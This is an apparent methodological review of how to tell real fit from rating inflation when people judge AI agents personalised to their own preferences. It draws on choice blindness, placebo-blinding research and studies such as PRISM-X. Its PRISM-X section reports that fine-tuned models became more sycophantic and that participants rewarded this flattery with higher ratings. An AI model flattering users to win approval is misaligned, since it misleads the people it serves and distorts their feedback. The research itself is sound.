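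Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people often notice a swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified most of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not report, a sign of surprise. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, so some swaps probably escape notice.

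Someone who says nothing about a swap may be going along with the researcher out of politeness, which would be a demand effect rather than a change of preference. Either way, a participant given a stranger's specification as their own might endorse it and then give a good rating to an agent that follows it. They would probably recognise a page of their own prose more easily than a tick on a scale. The risk of endorsing the wrong specification is greater if a language model has condensed an interview into a short profile, because the wording is unfamiliar even when the content is right.

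A participant's approval of such a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The same caution applies when people endorse statements they wrote long ago, as returning participants did in PRISM-X. Researchers could check this by telling participants that errors are possible and easy to report, giving some of them a stranger's profile labeled "your preferences", and counting how many object. None of the experiments described here did this with an AI agent's specification.

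### Questions that shape the preferences they collect

Researchers can influence a specification without trickery, through how they ask for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour, and must assume a rule for how people compare. If people follow a different rule, the system learns the wrong thing. The usual solution is to find a rule that describes people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the assumed rule.

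Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One rule was to prefer the clip with more points, and another was to prefer the clip in which the vehicle made better decisions, even if it had fewer points when the clip ended. Training people in either rule brought their answers close to it, and so did showing them the relevant score for each clip. Changing only the wording of the question worked only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer followed one of the rules, perhaps because they were tired.

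Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aimed to change how people express their preferences, not what they ultimately want. But in a study of personal agents, the person who states the preferences also rates the resulting agent. If they learned from the questions to judge an assistant by how concise it is, they may judge their own agent that way too. Their rating would then show that the agent follows the researcher's rule, which they might stop caring about once they used the agent at home.

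People also state preferences with a particular agent in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who trusts the car's driving will prefer the cliff road, while someone who doesn't will prefer the inland one, though both want to arrive safely.

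A simpler version with numbers shows how much the belief matters. A safe action earns 0 points. A risky one leads to a further decision, in which the agent gains 10 points if it decides well and loses 10 if it decides badly. If it decides well with probability *p*, then

expected value of the risky action = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

The risk is worth taking only if *p* is above 0.5. A person who believes that *p* is 0.9 expects to gain 8 points and will teach the agent to take the risk. If *p* is really 0.3, the agent will lose 4 points on average by taking it. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave. A personal agent's specification may therefore reflect both what its user wanted and how capable they thought the agent was at the time.

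### When a faithful agent gets a low rating

A user may learn from a few bad experiences that the agent is less capable than they thought, and wish it took fewer risks. They will then mark it down for doing what they asked. This is the opposite of self-consistency, and the rating understates how well the agent learned the specification.

Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A beginner who asks a coding assistant to explain every step may find the explanations tiresome six months later. In other cases the preference stays the same, but the user specified it badly. Someone who dislikes padding might write "keep it short" and get an agent that leaves out explanations they need. Poor wording may be one reason written instructions predicted choices slightly less well than earlier choices did in Ellis and Huang's lottery study.

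To distinguish drift from bad wording, researchers can ask participants to write a new specification when they rate the agent, without showing them the old one. If participants request something different, their preference has probably drifted. If they request the same thing but still dislike the result, the wording or the training is more likely to be at fault. Participants who remember their first specification may repeat it to be consistent, so this check will miss some drift.

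### How far any agent can agree with its user

Even without drift, people don't fully agree with themselves. Chen and Risen had 40 students rank the same 15 prints twice in one session, before making the critical choice. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86. Across both groups, 23% of students reversed the order of the two prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. In the two experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people repeated 93.3% and 83.3% of their choices when there was no swap.

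An agent can't be expected to match people's answers perfectly if they don't match their own. Suppose a person has a settled preference between two options but picks the wrong one with probability *e*, independently each time. Their two choices agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement with oneself = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If this is 83.3%, *e* is about 9%. An agent that copied the person's first choice would match their second 83.3% of the time. An agent that inferred their settled preference, for example from many related choices, would match their second choice about 91% of the time. This calculation treats all choices as equally error-prone, but people are less consistent when two options are close.

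For ratings, test-retest reliability limits how closely an agent can match a person's answers. If the reliability is *r*, even an agent that knew the person's settled preferences exactly would have an expected correlation of only √*r* with one set of their answers, or 0.9 when *r* is 0.81. If the person's preferences have also drifted, so that their old and new settled preferences correlate at 0.8, the limit for an agent that knows only the old ones is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

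Inconsistent answers also make it harder to build a good agent. Wu trained reward models on data in which 30% of the preferences were reversed. When the closest calls were reversed, the models' scores barely separated preferred answers from rejected ones. The models lost much less of this ability when the clearest preferences were reversed instead. People are also most likely to contradict themselves on close calls.

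Researchers can estimate the limit on predictive accuracy by having participants answer some questions twice. Ellis and Huang's best model predicted 74% of people's later lottery choices. That would be close to the limit if those people repeated only 65% of their own choices (a limit of about 77%), but well short of it if they repeated 80% (about 89%). Unreliable answers can't explain every poor result, though. The digital twins' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, which would be the limit only if the reliability of those people's answers were as low as 0.04.

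## Blinding and control designs that separate fit from inflation

Asking participants the same question twice shows how high an agent's score could go, but not how much of a high rating reflects fit rather than inflation. To measure that, researchers have to control what participants compare their own agent with, what they know about each agent, and who does the judging.

### What to compare the agent with

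Most studies compare the personalized agent with a generic one. This controls for users who score everything highly, but the personalized agent could still score higher because training improved its general quality, or because users inflate their ratings only for the agent they know is theirs.

Comparing a personal agent with one trained on everybody's pooled preferences removes most of the general improvement from the comparison. This control suits a company deciding whether personal agents are worth the cost, because the pooled agent is what its users would otherwise get. It isolates fit less well, because the pooled agent learns from far more data and may write better answers for that reason, so the comparison may understate fit. Participants who know which agent is theirs can still favour it.

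Using a stranger's agent as the control avoids the imbalance in data. Researchers can shuffle the list of participants and give each person their own agent and the next person's, with the last person getting the first person's. Every agent then appears once as somebody's own and once as a stranger's, so differences in general quality cancel out. Drawing the stranger at random also avoids distorting fit, which would look small if the stranger had similar tastes and large if researchers deliberately picked the most different person.

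*Sham personalisation* is the equivalent of a placebo pill. Participants answer all the questions, but the researchers ignore the answers and give everybody the same generic agent, called "your agent". The Iowa audiologists did much the same when they programmed decoy hearing aids in front of people and then swapped them. If participants rate the sham agent higher than the same agent under its real name, the difference is inflation. If they rate a real personal agent higher than the sham one, with both called "your agent", the difference is fit plus any difference in quality, provided the name raises both ratings equally. Researchers seldom use this control. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found 27 publications on human-computer interaction that dealt with placebo effects. Only four of them tested a working system against a sham one.

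### What the judge knows

Hiding the labels is the simplest way to stop participants from favouring their own agent. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a game with AI partners known only by the names of colours. Their model of people's choices included a separate term for a general preference for whichever partner came first. Randomising the order can stop such a preference from helping either agent. Neutral names remove the effects of knowing which agent is one's own, as long as participants can't work it out, but not self-consistency, because people can still approve of behaviour they asked for.

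A delay between stating preferences and testing the agent gives people time to forget their exact words and the work they put in. But it doesn't undo a preference that the questions created, and people's tastes may change in the meantime, which would lower fit.

Researchers can also have outside judges read a participant's specification and rate how well each agent's answers follow it, without knowing which agent was trained on it. These judges did no work on the agent and have no earlier statements to defend. However, they can only compare the agent with what the participant wrote, so they will rate an agent highly if it follows a badly worded specification.

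Researchers can measure fit without ratings by scoring how well an agent predicts choices held out of its training, provided participants make those choices before seeing any agent's predictions. Subtracting the score of an agent trained on a stranger's preferences removes credit for predictions that anybody's agent would get right. Participants may still choose in line with what they said earlier, so self-consistency may still raise the score. The score also doesn't measure whether they would enjoy using the agent.

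### Crossing the agent with its label

Researchers can measure fit and inflation in the same study by varying an agent's true *provenance* (whose preferences they built it from) separately from the provenance stated on its label. This gives four average ratings, one for each combination.

| | Labelled "yours" | Labelled "someone else's" |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent | *a* | *b* |
| Stranger's agent | *c* | *d* |

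An open-label study has only *a* and *d*, because its labels are always true. Its gap, *a* − *d*, reflects differences in both the agent and the label.

With all four ratings, researchers can measure the effect of fit twice, once under each label (*a* − *c* and *b* − *d*). They can also measure the effect of the label twice, once on each agent (*a* − *b* and *c* − *d*). The averages are

average fit effect = ½[(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)]

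average label effect = ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

When we add them, *b* and *c* cancel:

average fit effect + average label effect = ½(2*a* − 2*d*) = *a* − *d*

So the usual open-label gap equals the average fit effect plus the average label effect. This holds for any four numbers, even if the label and the agent's behaviour strengthen each other. If the word "yours" makes people notice real ways their own agent suits them, *a* − *b* will be larger than *c* − *d*, and each average will contain half that difference. Researchers should therefore report all four effects as well as the averages.

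The study needs only two groups. One group rates both agents with true labels, and the other rates both with the labels swapped. In each group, researchers subtract the rating of the stranger's agent from the rating of the participant's own agent, which gives *a* − *d* with true labels and *b* − *c* with swapped ones. The average fit effect is half the sum of these gaps, and the average label effect is half their difference (true minus swapped). A third group without labels would show whether "yours" raises ratings or "someone else's" lowers them.

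The design counts as fit any preference that the questionnaire created, because such a preference raises the rating under either label. The only way to detect this is to vary whether people state their preferences before or after they give the ratings.

### Dividing the label effect

The word "yours" can raise a rating through any of the four sources of inflation. Researchers can at least partly separate these sources by checking whether the label's effect changes with the circumstances.

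Researchers can test for effort justification by varying how long participants spend answering questions about their preferences, while building every agent from only the first ten minutes of answers. If the label effect is larger after an hour of questions than after ten minutes, the extra work is a likely reason. To test for demand characteristics, researchers can tell some participants that the person collecting the ratings built the system and tell others that an outside company did. A larger label effect in the first group suggests that participants are being polite to the builder.

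A delay between elicitation and judgment mainly tests self-consistency. The label "yours" can remind people of what they asked for, and they may defend the agent to stay consistent with that request. If the label effect shrinks after a month, the cause could be fading memory of either the specification or the effort. Comparing the decline after long and short elicitations helps separate these explanations, because pride in the work should fade most among those who did the most.

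When the elicitation is short, the builder is absent and participants barely remember their specification, the remaining inflation in ratings can be attributed to expectation. This attribution is only approximate, because a longer questionnaire can also make people expect a better agent, and an hour with a friendly researcher gives them more reason to be polite. Asking participants how well they expect the agent to match them, before they use it, would show whether the groups also differ in expectation.

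Crossing the four combinations of agent and label with two lengths, two builders and two delays produces 32 conditions. Detecting a difference between two label effects also takes about four times as many people as detecting a single label effect of the same size. Most researchers would do better to add only the factor they worry about most.

### Agents that participants recognise

*Unblinding* occurs when participants work out from an agent's behaviour whether it was trained on their preferences. For example, if someone writes "no waffle, just the bottom line" and one of two unlabelled agents begins its answer with "Bottom line:", they will know at once which agent is theirs.

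Medical trials have the same problem when participants can guess which treatment they are getting. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, describe a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help against colds. The vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, so some participants worked out which they were taking. Among those who had not, the vitamin brought no benefit. *Evidence versus expectancy* (2024) reports on a trial of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in which the control group received another drug to make guessing harder. At the first session, 93.6% of participants still guessed correctly.

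Researchers can't completely disguise a personal agent either, because any agent that fits its user must show some trace of the specification in its behaviour. They can only remove the traces that are unrelated to how well it fits.

One way to blind users is to have a separate language model reword both agents' answers, removing borrowed phrases, names and personal details. But rewording also changes the tone, and some users' preferences were about tone, so the ratings then mostly measure whether the agent got the content right.

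Researchers can also match the two agents' answers in length and layout. This removes an obvious clue to which agent was trained on the participant's preferences, but it also removes what some participants asked for. If a participant wanted two-sentence answers and both agents give answers of equal length, the study understates fit. Researchers could match the answers for half the questions and leave the rest unmatched, which would show how much of the gap in ratings between the agents depends on length and layout.

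A third way is to test decisions on which the participant's own agent and the stranger's agent disagree. If one agent picks the early train and the other the late one, participants can judge the bare choices without reading a word of either agent's prose. Topics that the specification never mentioned are best, because participants can't recognise a preference they never stated. Each such question is also more informative than one on which the agents agree. But a test made up only of disagreements exaggerates how much personalisation matters in everyday use. If the agents disagree on a share *q* of ordinary requests, and participants prefer their own agent's choice in a share *w* of those, then

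net advantage over all requests = *q*(2*w* − 1)

If two agents disagree on 20% of requests, and users prefer the agent trained on their own preferences in 70% of those cases, they prefer that agent on 14% of all requests and the other agent on 6%, a net advantage of 8 percentage points.

Before the study starts, researchers can check whether their disguise works. Kolahi, Bang and Park (2009), in *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials*, recommend asking an independent panel to tell the real treatment from the control. For personal agents, the panel would read a specification and guess which of two answers came from it. Panel members who guess correctly should say what gave it away. Researchers should reword the answers further if the clue was a copied phrase, but not if it was a decision that follows from the person's values, since the study is meant to test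 such decisions.

### Checking the blind

After the ratings, researchers can ask participants whether each agent was theirs, with "don't know" as an option. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed what is now a standard way to score the answers. For each group separately,

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

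The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance.

Suppose 100 people have rated their own agent under a neutral name. Fifty think it was theirs, 20 think it was someone else's and 30 don't know, so the index is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.30. This could happen if 30 people recognised their agent, 40 guessed at random and 30 said they didn't know. Another 100 people have rated a stranger's agent. Forty-five correctly say it was someone else's, 25 think it was theirs and 30 don't know, so the index is 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, blinding is successful when the index is below 0.2 in either direction, so this blind has partly failed.

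Researchers need to look at both groups' guesses together to judge blinding. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, discuss an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly. Their index was 1, which taken alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. However, 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, for an index of −0.81. Because nearly all the patients believed they had real acupuncture, that belief could explain little of the difference between the groups. *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (2016) calls this pattern "wishful thinking" and counts it as effective blinding. It could easily occur with personal agents if most people assume that any pleasant agent is theirs.

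*New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* (2012) points out that people may also answer "don't know" out of caution when they have a good idea of which treatment was given. Researchers can check by asking them to guess anyway. In a statin trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, 246 patients who first answered "don't know" later guessed, and 124 of them, almost exactly half, were right.

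The timing of the question also matters. Participants asked before the ratings may start looking for clues, while those asked afterwards may base their guess on how much they liked the agent.

### What a correct guess means

Webster and colleagues illustrate the problem with two patients who both correctly believe they are taking a real antidepressant. One noticed a dry mouth, a known side effect, inferred that the pill was real, and felt better because of that belief. The other felt better first and concluded from this that the pill was real. Unblinding biased the result only in the first case. Similarly, believing that an agent was trained on their preferences may lead users to like it, or they may infer the training from how much they like the agent.

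Suppose 100 people rate their own agent, 100 rate a stranger's, and everybody gives either a 6 or a 4.

| | Guessed "mine", rated 6 | Guessed "not mine", rated 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own agent | 70 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Stranger's agent | 30 | 70 | 4.6 |

Fit alone or inflation alone could produce every number in the table. In the first case, 70 people like their own agent, only 30 like a stranger's, and everyone assumes that an agent they like must be theirs. The gap of 0.8 points is then all fit. In the second case, the agents don't fit at all, but 70 people recognise their own agent by its phrases and 30 mistake a stranger's for theirs. The gap is then all inflation, because everyone gives a 6 to the agent they believe is theirs and a 4 to any other.

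Researchers sometimes try to correct for unblinding by comparing only people who made the same guess. Here, everyone who guessed "mine" gave a 6 and everyone who guessed "not mine" gave a 4, so the corrected gap is zero, which is right in the second case but wrong in the first. *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’* (2023) presents a method of adjusting for guesses and warns that the adjustment can hide a real effect when people guess correctly because the treatment helped them.

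Asking people why they guessed as they did can help show what gave the condition away. In the study of small doses of psychedelics that the paper reanalyses, 55% of participants said they had relied mainly on bodily sensations and 23% on mental benefits, which suggested that side effects had revealed the drug. With personal agents, "it used my expression" would suggest that the person had recognised their own wording, while "it gave good advice" would suggest that they had guessed from the agent's quality. But people can invent convincing reasons for choices they never made, so their explanations aren't conclusive.

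Random labels avoid the difficulty because they are assigned before anyone uses the agent, so liking the agent can't influence the label. Researchers should therefore compare people by the label they received, even if some didn't believe it, and use the guesses only to judge how convincing the labels were.

### How much blinding matters in medicine

Medical researchers have compared blinded and unblinded studies on a scale that nobody has attempted with personal agents, and their two best-known estimates disagree. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 12 trials that randomly assigned a total of 3,869 patients to blinded or unblinded versions of the same comparison. When patients reported their own symptoms, lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 0.56 SD on average (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71).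 In the invented agent study, that would be 0.67 points, or three quarters of the gap.

The MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no clear bias from lack of blinding. It compared blinded with unblinded trials of the same treatment, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For patient-reported outcomes, the ratio of the odds ratios was 0.91 (credible interval 0.61 to 1.34), where a value below 1 means that unblinded trials reported larger benefits. A standard conversion, which multiplies the logarithm of this ratio by √3/π, gives an exaggeration of about 0.05 SD. The interval runs from an exaggeration of 0.27 SD to an understatement of 0.16 SD.

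Each estimate has a weakness. MetaBLIND compares different trials, which may differ in more than blinding. Unblinded trials may be less strict about whether patients follow the treatment, which would weaken the measured effects and could hide a bias. Only 33 of the 132 trials behind the figure for patients' own reports were blinded. When Moustgaard and colleagues left out the trials whose blinding was unclear, the ratio moved from below 1 to 1.10, where 1 means blinding made no difference.

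Random assignment protects the 2014 estimate from such differences, but all 12 trials tested complementary medicine, and ten tested acupuncture. In those ten, the bias averaged 0.63 SD, but it is the difference between sham acupuncture and no acupuncture, so it includes any relief that patients really felt. In the other two trials, which tested a herbal cold remedy and healing at a distance, the bias averaged 0.17 SD and could have been zero. Those patients had little contact with a practitioner and perhaps little hope of a benefit.

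Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of the question and concluded that unblinded trials may modestly exaggerate benefits. They had low confidence in most of the estimates, and studies that compared blinded and unblinded patients within the same trial found larger effects of blinding. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (2018) analyzed 540 dental and oral-health trials and found that those with inadequate patient blinding exaggerated treatment effects by 0.12 SD.

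An open-label agent study with a long personal interview resembles the acupuncture trials more than a typical drug trial, because participants get individual attention from an interviewer, know what they received, and report on their own experience. A chatbot study with a short online form is closer to the trial of the cold remedy. Measures that don't depend on self-report look safer in both kinds of study. One acupuncture trial also had blinded observers time how fast 560 patients with arthritis could get up and walk, and on that measure the lack of patient blinding made a difference of only 0.02 SD. Held-out choices and outside judges should offer some of the same protection.

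### False labels and consent

Sham personalisation and swapped labels both require researchers to mislead participants, which is common in placebo research. In 10 of the 12 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed, patients believed they were comparing two real treatments, but one was a placebo. In *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, participants thought the aim was to compare two fitting procedures, and the university's ethics board approved the protocol. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, a 2026 psilocybin study, told volunteers in writing that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, but psilocybin was the only drug it used.

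Researchers could instead warn participants that some labels will be wrong. This is more honest, but it weakens the belief they want to study. When half the labels are false, as in a balanced 2 by 2 design, a participant who knows this has no reason to believe any of them. If three in four are true, someone who sees "yours" should be 75% sure that the agent is theirs, and someone who sees "someone else's" should be 25% sure. That difference is half as large as it would be if people trusted the labels completely, so the label effect will probably be smaller too.

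Medical trials suggest that the warning reduces the placebo effect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also looked at 12 trials in which patients knew they might get a placebo. The placebo groups did better than untreated groups by 0.26 SD, compared with 0.63 SD in the acupuncture trials that kept the placebo secret. The trials tested different treatments, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

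As a compromise, researchers can tell participants at the start that some details will be withheld until the end, and ask for their consent. After the last rating, the researchers explain which labels were false and why, and let people withdraw their data. This *debriefing* matters more here than in a study of video players. Someone who read a stranger's specification as their own may have begun to accept its opinions, so researchers should show them their real one again and point out the differences. The stranger also needs protection, because a specification can reveal a person's health, politics or family life, and an agent built from it may repeat those details to whoever tests it. Researchers should therefore get participants' consent before letting others use their agents, and should remove identifying details.

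False labels can also be dangerous. A driver who believes a car brakes the way they do may watch the road less closely, and an assistive device with someone else's settings could injure its wearer. Such studies should use a simulator, or use settings that are safe for everyone and mislead participants only about where the settings came from.

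## What studies of agents fitted to their own judges have found

No study in this section combines all of these controls. None swapped the labels on people's own agents and strangers' agents, so none measured fit and inflation separately in the same people. But the two largest studies hid from participants which system was personal, and the personal system did slightly better in one and no better in the other.

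### Four unlabelled models, two years later

In PRISM-X, the 530 returning participants each held four rounds of conversation: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing, a topic the 2023 study had not included. In each round they typed an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models, and picked the reply they preferred and the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The models had neutral names such as "Model A", which the researchers reassigned each round, so correctly guessing which model was "Model A" in one round did not help participants identify the models in the next.

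| Model | Preferred first reply | Rating (0–100), compared with original | "Personalised to you" (0–100), compared with original | Weekly price offered, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 31.8% | +5.78 | +6.99 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +5.54 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Original with a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.61 | −3.88 | −$0.22 |

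Each price is the most a participant said they would pay for a subscription. Kirk and colleagues told participants that a high enough bid could win them access, and explained only at the end that no subscriptions were available.

Each participant's own model came first on every measure in the table, but its lead over the pooled model was small. The ratings had an SD of about 24.9 points after adjusting for model, topic and technical errors, so the own model led the original by 0.23 SD. It led the pooled model by 1.46 points, or 0.06 SD, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.11 SD. Participants ranked their own model above the pooled one about 51% of the time.

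Telling people a study's hypothesis moves their answers by 0.21 SD on average, which would be about five points on this scale. If participants had known which model was trained on their own preferences, demand effects alone could have produced a lead more than three times as large as the one they gave it when rating blind.

Even the 1.46-point lead depends on how Kirk and colleagues handled failed replies. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer. The pooled model failed more often than the others, and a failure on the first reply lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The researchers got 1.46 by adjusting statistically for these failures. When they instead dropped the affected conversations, the lead was 0.9 points, and when they dropped every participant who had seen an error, it was 0.4.

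The lead's small size doesn't show that people want much the same things from a chatbot, because more data, fresher data or a larger model might have produced a better fit. Each person had supplied only about 46 ratings on average, two years earlier, and the answers they rated came from models instructed to stay under 50 words.

### Length and flattery

The two fine-tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the model given a description of the participant. Adjusting for length reduces the own model's lead over the original from 5.78 to 3.26 points, and the pooled model's lead from 4.33 to 2.54. After this adjustment, the own model is 0.72 points ahead of the pooled model, and the two are equally likely to be ranked first.

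Kirk and colleagues suggest that individual tuning does more than lengthen answers, because each user's own model kept an advantage over the original after this adjustment. But the pooled model kept about the same share of its advantage in the ratings, so most of the remaining advantage probably comes from training on anybody's feedback. The adjustment could also overcorrect, since some people want long answers and conversations tend to grow when people enjoy them.

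Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree too readily and give unearned praise. A language model that graded the conversations from 1 to 10 scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 higher on sycophancy. Among answers of similar length and otherwise similar style, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy therefore corresponds to roughly 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the own model's lead over the pooled model. Ratings rose even more with specific detail, by 4.88 points for each point on the grader's scale, and the fine-tuned models were also more specific.

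Flattery is part of an agent's behavior, so hiding the labels doesn't remove it, and it counts as general quality if most people enjoy it. But it weakens the link between a high rating and the preferences people stated. Participants' 2023 statements included requests for honesty and impartiality, and few people would think to ask an AI to agree with them more.

### Liking a model and thinking it personal

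In 79.4% of rounds, participants preferred the reply they called most personalised. If the two choices had been unrelated, they would have matched about a quarter of the time. Participants may have liked a model because they recognised it as theirs, or guessed it was theirs because they liked it.

The results for the other models favour the second explanation. Only one model had a written description of the participant in its instructions, and people rated it the least likely to know their preferences. They thought the pooled model was more likely to know them than the original, although neither had information about them as individuals. On first replies, they didn't pick their own model as the most personalised significantly more often than they picked the pooled one (p = 0.22).

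Most participants (71%) said they could tell the models apart, but working out which one had learned from their own ratings is much harder. If they could rarely identify their own model, they could rarely favour it for being theirs, so expectation and politeness are unlikely to explain its small lead. Effort justification is an unlikely explanation for the same reason, and because participants had made the effort two years earlier.

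Participants' behaviour is harder to interpret than their ratings. After the first replies, they were slightly more likely to write back first to their own model than to the original. But the model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they later said they preferred only 30–39% of the time.

Shorter replies explain the low ratings of the model with a written description more simply than a dislike of personalisation does. Adjusting for reply length removes the model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings, and part of its disadvantage in ratings. Some participants' descriptions contained only demographic facts such as age and employment, while others also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their statements, conversations and ratings. The richer descriptions scored only 0.9 points higher, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small open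 models and didn't optimise the instructions, and they expect this kind of personalisation to work better in leading commercial systems.

### Approving a statement from two years ago

After the last conversation, participants reread the statement about AI behaviour that they had written in 2023. Of the 530 participants, 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that stated preferences are fairly stable. They may be right, but people also have a reason to stand by their own words, and nobody read a stranger's statement for comparison. When the researchers invited participants to edit the text until it was right, 46.8% changed something, usually only slightly.

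Requests for personalised guidance were the only theme that became significantly more common in the edited statements, rising from 42.2% of participants in 2023 to 49.8%. By the time they edited their statements, participants had spent most of an hour answering questions about which model felt personalised to them, so taking part in the study may have led some of them to ask for this.

### A stranger's code in the same model

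PRISM-X did not have participants judge an agent fitted to someone else, although adding one would have required no further training. The personalised system places each participant's code before the conversation, so the researchers could have swapped in another participant's code.

The researchers trained the personalised system on each comparison both with the participant's code and with a generic code meant for people it has no data on. They trained the pooled model by a different procedure, without codes. The personalised system's lead of 1.46 points therefore combines the effect of having one's own code with any effect of the different training procedures. Comparing a person's own code with a stranger's within the same model would have removed the effect of training procedure. Comparing it with the generic code would have shown whether the personal code adds anything to what the same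 model does for everybody.

The study also had no open-label group, so it doesn't show how much telling people that a model was theirs would have raised their ratings. It does give a good estimate of how people rate their own model when they don't know it is theirs.

The researchers also used GPT-4o as an artificial outside judge. It received a participant's demographics, statement and self-description, read the four conversations, and ranked the models from that participant's point of view. Its first choice matched the participant's in 40.1% of rounds, compared with 25% by chance and 68.8% agreement between participants' own ratings and rankings. Overall, it ranked the pooled model above the participants' own models, the reverse of the participants' order. The fit may have been too subtle to detect from a written profile, or there may have been little fit to detect. GPT-4o was also a poor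 judge because position affected its rankings. The conversations were in random order, yet it ranked the first one top 33.8% of the time and the last one only 15.0%.

### Five days of personalised advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, measured separately whether people felt a chatbot was personal and whether they thought it was good. The trial had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Before the conversations began, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events, which the researchers presented as an eligibility check. It typically took 26 minutes. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that received a summary of their answers, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or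 one that received neither. Participants did not learn which chatbot they had used until after the study.

This design excludes several sources of inflation. All three groups did the same work on the questionnaire, so effort justification can't explain a difference between them. Participants saw no label that would make them expect a personal chatbot. They also hadn't said how a chatbot should behave, so they had no request to stay consistent with.

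Participants still noticed that the chatbot seemed to know them, even though it had been instructed not to reveal that it had information about them. At the end, they rated how well the chatbot knew them and how far it had personalised its answers. Compared with the control group, ratings were 0.79 SD higher among people with the questionnaire-based chatbot and 0.67 SD higher among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

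The three groups' opinions of the chatbot hardly differed. Closeness to it averaged 4.22 with the questionnaire summary, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. They also found it about equally competent, friendly and appropriate, and its perceived usefulness rose at a similar pace in all three groups.

These results count against a strong expectation effect from feeling known, which should have led the two personalised groups to rate their chatbots higher. Such an effect could still have been present if something else lowered ratings by a similar amount, and there is some sign of this. After the first conversation, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, by 0.35 SD with memory and 0.41 SD with the questionnaire summary.

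Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot knows things about them before they have any rapport with it. But on the first day, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember and, as the researchers note, differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions for how to personalise. Those instructions may have made the advice less useful or less welcome to anyone. A fourth group, given the same instructions and a stranger's questionnaire summary, would have shown whether participants' own information offset any such effect.

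The trial also can't rule out small benefits. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of 0.30 SD, so they could easily have missed one of 0.06 SD, which was the own model's lead over the pooled model in PRISM-X. They also gave the chatbots personal information instead of training them on anyone's preferences, so the result applies only by analogy to personal agents built from stated preferences. Knowing that someone wants blunt answers might improve advice about an argument with their sister, even if knowing that they like hiking does not.

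Perceived competence rose by 0.14 scale points a day and closeness by 0.15, whether or not the chatbot had any personal information. This matters for any study that follows people over several sessions, because a researcher who had tested only the chatbot with memory might have concluded that people valued it more as it gathered more information about them.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, researchers simulated a week in the lives of 1,000 invented people and used the results to train an assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and adapts to each user through simple feedback. The 34 human participants became more satisfied with the assistant, and trusted it more, as it adapted over several sessions. Given the results of the DeepMind trial, a rise in satisfaction and trust over time is weak evidence of better fit unless it is larger than the rise with an assistant that doesn't adapt.

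The participants also tended to prefer the personalised assistant's replies. This may be because the replies fit their individual preferences, or because the replies were better in general. Training on the simulated people may have taught the assistant something about timing, tone or detail that suits many users.

### Choosing the agent that predicts better

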